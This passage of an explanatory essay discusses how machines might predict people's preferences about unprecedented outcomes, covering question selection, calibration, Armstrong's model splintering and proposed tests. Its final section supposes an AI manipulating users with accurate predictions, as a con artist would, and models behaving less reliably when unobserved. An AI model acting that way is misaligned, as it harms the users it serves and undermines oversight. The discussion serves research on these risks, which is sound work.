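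Treating one object as another can also hide what is new about it. Wet clay might ruin the sketchbook in the same bag, but the robot gives it the value of a dry paintbrush. The researchers prove that the substitution causes little error if the two objects are similar enough with respect to the intent. But they measure error against the value the learned reward function would have given the clay directly, and they describe that function as unreliable for unseen objects. So the proof doesn't show that either value matches what the person wants.

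A stand-in for the sleep drug is even harder to identify, because the drug keeps people awake like coffee, frees up time like a holiday and carries risks like other medicines. An observer using de Font-Reaulx's method would consider these effects separately instead of looking for a single stand-in.

Some evidence from real people suggests that a summary of someone's character helps. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, trained a language model to write a short description of a user from a few choices and then use it to answer new questions. For example, if someone preferred a museum trip with the children to a bar crawl, the model might infer that they are family-oriented and recommend a family-friendly part of Mexico. People preferred its answers to those of an unpersonalized model 70% of the time, but its answers may have been better for everybody. Giving people answers meant for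 somebody else would help show how much the description contributed.

### Finding the question that separates two explanations

When a person's past choices fit two explanations, asking one question can be more useful than observing many more choices of the same kind. Suppose Priya has turned down overtime ten times. She may want more time for her own projects, or she may be tired. If the observer first thought these explanations equally probable, and both make a refusal equally likely, the ten refusals don't change that.

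The difference matters for the sleep drug. Suppose someone who wants more time would take it with probability 0.8, and someone who wants rest would take it with probability 0.2. The prediction for Priya is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin.

To choose a question, the observer can calculate how much each one should reduce this uncertainty. If *p* is the probability of one explanation, the uncertainty in bits is

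H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

It is 1 when the explanations are equally probable and 0 when the observer is certain. A question's information gain is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the answer. Here are three questions, with made-up probabilities:

| Question | Chance of "yes" if she wants time | Chance of "yes" if she wants rest | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
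| Would you turn down overtime again? | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Are you often tired at work? | 40% | 80% | 0.12 |
| On a free evening, would you rather work on a project than go to bed early? | 95% | 5% | 0.71 |

If Priya says she would rather work on a project, the probability that she wants time rises to 0.95, and the predicted probability that she will take the drug becomes 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. If she says she would rather go to bed, the predicted probability that she will take the drug falls to 0.23.

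The calculation compares only explanations the observer has already thought of. If Priya distrusts new medicines, none of these questions would reveal it, and 0.77 could be much too high.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) used information gain, among other methods, to find out how simulated users wanted problems explained. Its system, CAPE, first learns from many users' complete preferences which ones go together. For instance, someone who dislikes a conversational tone may want formal definitions. CAPE then asks a new user five questions and estimates the rest of their preferences. On a scale from 0 (knowing nothing about users' preferences) to 100 (knowing all of them), it scored between 77 and 87 in four subject areas. Using the average user's preferences without asking anything scored between 72 and 82.

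Choosing the questions carefully helped only slightly. After five questions, CAPE had closed 24% of the remaining gap, compared with 21% when it asked questions at random. Most of the benefit came from knowing which preferences go together, which CAPE learned from other users. It would have no such data about an outcome nobody had considered. Bose and colleagues also say they don't address how to help users form preferences about things they haven't yet considered.

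Language models have not been very good at choosing questions on their own. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) found that the models' questions in a simplified shopping task revealed little. A program that picked questions to reduce uncertainty did better with fewer questions. More recent research, cited by Bose and colleagues, found that leading models' attempts to ask about preferences led to answers that fit the user worse than a generic answer in 29% of cases.

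### Knowing when to leave the decision to the person

A machine's prediction of 77% is more useful if the machine is calibrated, meaning that things it gives a 77% chance happen about 77% of the time. A machine can be calibrated without using any information about individuals. If half of all people would take the sleep drug, a machine that gives everyone a 50% chance of taking it is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish Priya from anyone else. A machine whose predictions about songs are calibrated may still make overconfident predictions about drugs.

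*Agentic-Priors* (2026) provides some evidence that language models can improve a machine's confidence estimates as well as its guesses. A language model supplies the prior, or starting estimate, of someone's preferences, which the machine updates after each choice it sees the person make. Such a prior could replace the arbitrary guess about the unseen item D in the earlier worked example. On three datasets, a machine with an uninformed prior was as accurate as one with the language model's prior after seeing a single choice. But the machine with the language model's prior still did better on log-loss, a score that penalizes confident mistakes. Statistical models that had learned from other people's choices did better still.

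Whether a machine should act on a prediction also depends on what a mistake would cost. If *p* is the probability that its prediction is right, *m* the cost of a mistake and *c* the cost of asking the person, it should ask when

(1 − *p*) × *m* > *c*

This assumes that asking would settle the matter. With *p* = 0.77 and a loss of 5 from asking, the machine should go ahead if a mistake would mean a loss of 10, because the expected loss from acting is 2.3. If a mistake would mean a loss of 100, the expected loss is 23, so the machine should ask. On this evidence, a machine could reasonably send Priya a leaflet about the sleep drug, but it shouldn't give her the drug without asking.

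An overconfident machine will ask too rarely, so how well this rule works depends on how accurate the machine's probabilities are. GIFT doesn't yet calibrate its confidence or abstain when uncertain, and Amin and colleagues suggest that future versions could ask the user more questions. Asking isn't always possible, for example when a patient is in a coma. When an outcome is new to someone, their answer is also partly a guess about how they will feel. Still, people usually have a right to make mistakes about their own lives, which is a reason to ask them even when the machine might predict better.

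### When an outcome breaks familiar concepts

Suppose Priya has told her phone never to disturb her before seven in the morning. She then takes the drug and never sleeps again. Her instruction is still clear, but she gave it when she still slept. The phone can now ring at four if she only wanted to protect her sleep, but not if she also valued a few quiet hours.

Stuart Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, has written about such cases for years. He calls the problem model splintering, which happens when the world or someone's understanding of it changes and the concepts they were using no longer fit. Concept extrapolation is the task of extending those concepts to the new situation. When people's preferences depend on the concepts, he calls the task value generalization.

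Armstrong thinks this is harder than revising a scientific theory. Scientists refined the concept of heat and dropped the idea of a vital force because experiments showed which concepts helped them explain the world. A machine told to prevent human suffering can't drop the concept of suffering just because a description of brain cells works without it. And if people later disagree about whether some new state counts as suffering, no experiment will settle the disagreement.

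He suggests that, roughly, people in such situations notice that something doesn't fit their usual concepts, look for concepts that do apply, and weigh these to reach a verdict. Even a machine that could do only the first step would be useful, because it could stop and ask somebody. Priya's phone, for example, could ask what she wants now that she doesn't sleep.

There is still little evidence that machines can learn this. In a well-known failure, an image classifier learned to recognize snow instead of wolves because all its pictures of wolves had snow in them. Armstrong reports that an algorithm solved a similar problem, in which every picture of a tank was taken on a cloudy day, by separating darkness from the presence of a tank. But he accepts that a large image model might pass such a test just because it had seen enough tanks in other weather.

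He also gave Claude Fable 5 a riddle based on the story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a man grabs one of his "fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is too small, pale and stupid to be human. Claude identified the story but never suggested that the fellow might be a chicken. Armstrong takes this as a sign that language models rely too much on the description they receive. But this was a single, deliberately misleading prompt, and many people would probably have made the same mistake.

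One critic replied that language models learn from so much human writing that their values should extend to about as many situations as people's do, and that the models should be uncertain in the situations that would puzzle people. If that is right, the problem may need no special method. Armstrong answers, in part, that a model can discuss concepts well once somebody has chosen them, but that choosing the right ones is the difficult part. He also says that if models do start to generalize well by themselves, making sure that they extend human values too becomes more urgent.

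Armstrong admits that treating all this as one problem is a judgement call, and that it may be several unrelated ones. He thinks any method that worked would also make AI systems more capable in general, so he proposes developing it in a company that keeps the research private. That might limit misuse but would also make his claims harder for others to check. The hardest thing to check is what counts as a correct extension. In Priya's case, a reasonable standard is whether she would approve of what the phone did once she understood the new situation.

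### A test that would count as evidence

Few of the results so far show that a machine can predict a real person's reaction to something truly new. A better test would use an outcome that participants haven't considered but will soon experience. Suppose a company is about to release a device unlike anything on sale, and 400 people agree to try it for three months. At the end, each can keep it or exchange it for £200.

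1. Before anyone tries the device, researchers interview the participants about their lives and ask whether they expect to keep it.
2. Friends, statistical models and language models estimate the probability that each participant will keep it. The researchers hide these predictions from the participants, so that the predictions can't influence their choices.
3. After three months, the researchers record who keeps the device. They ask again a year later, in case people change their minds.

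The researchers should pick a device that divides people, so that a machine can't score well by making the same prediction for everyone. If 55% of participants keep the device, predicting that everyone will keep it scores only 55%. With 400 participants, chance alone can easily move a score by about five percentage points, so a score of 57% would show little, while 65% would be impressive.

Nobody knows in advance what share of people will keep a new device, so the researchers should also compare the machine with the best earlier estimate of that share. A machine could beat this estimate just by being more accurate about people in general. To test whether its predictions are specific to individuals, the researchers can reassign them to other participants, as Ahn and colleagues did.

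The test should also distinguish understanding people's reasons from applying a rule of thumb. Moore and colleagues point out that a classic theory-of-mind test asks where a character will look for an object, and people can pass it by assuming that people look for things where they last saw them, without thinking about the character's beliefs. In the device test, the researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that the device records nearby conversations. A machine that understood why people wanted the device should predict that those who care a lot about privacy will be more likely to give it back, and that others will hardly change their minds.

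### What researchers can test before an outcome has happened

Nobody can run this test for the sleep drug, but researchers could describe the drug in detail, give people time to discuss it, and check whether a machine predicts what each of them says. They could also change the description, such as by adding a small risk of illness, and see whether the machine predicts whose answers change. They could test parts of the prediction separately, such as how much someone values a free evening or dreads a hospital visit.

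Researchers could also test predictions against past events. For example, they could train a language model only on text written before the first Covid lockdowns, give it interviews conducted before then, and have it predict how each person interviewed would feel about months of working from home. To check the predictions, they would need records of what the same people said later, and they would have to make sure the training data contained no later text.

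They could also measure how quickly accuracy falls as outcomes become less familiar. If a machine predicts people's preferences well for new songs, less well for new flats and no better than the average person for a first child, there is little reason to trust its predictions about the sleep drug. If its accuracy hardly falls, there is more reason to trust it, though it could still be less accurate for an unprecedented outcome.

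Researchers can at least check whether a machine recognizes that a newly described disaster would be bad, and it would be alarming if it didn't. But none of these methods can show how people would feel after living through something that has never happened.

### Would the machine do what it predicts people want?

A machine that correctly predicts that Priya wants more free time could use that prediction to help her get it or, as a con artist would, to sell her something useless by promising that it will save her time. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that personalized systems may become overly persuasive. De Font-Reaulx sets the issue aside by assuming that the machine already aims to maximize its estimate of a person's preferences, *V*′, though nothing in his formula gives a machine that aim.

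De Font-Reaulx has a reasonable case for working on prediction anyway. A machine with good aims can still do harm if it misjudges what people want. He also thinks people's attitude to catastrophes should be easy to infer, which he considers good news for long-term safety. If designers can build a machine that acts on *V*′, making *V*′ accurate solves a large part of the problem. Armstrong's critic goes further and suggests that language models pick up human motives along with human knowledge. People care about being known as trustworthy, so models that learn from their writing should mostly behave well, though less reliably when nobody is watching.

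Armstrong thinks prediction alone achieves much less. An AI that could work out which values people would want it to have might still follow completely different ones. He wants to build value generalization into a machine's goals from the start, so that it acts on human values as it extends them. But his proposal needs a way to give a machine those goals, just as de Font-Reaulx's does.

The two sides could learn from testing systems trained toward goals that conflict with what users want. Researchers could give a shopping assistant accurate predictions of each user's preferences, train it to increase sales, and then see whether it recommends a profitable product that a particular user would regret buying. If it did, more accurate predictions wouldn't solve the problem and might make the assistant better at selling.
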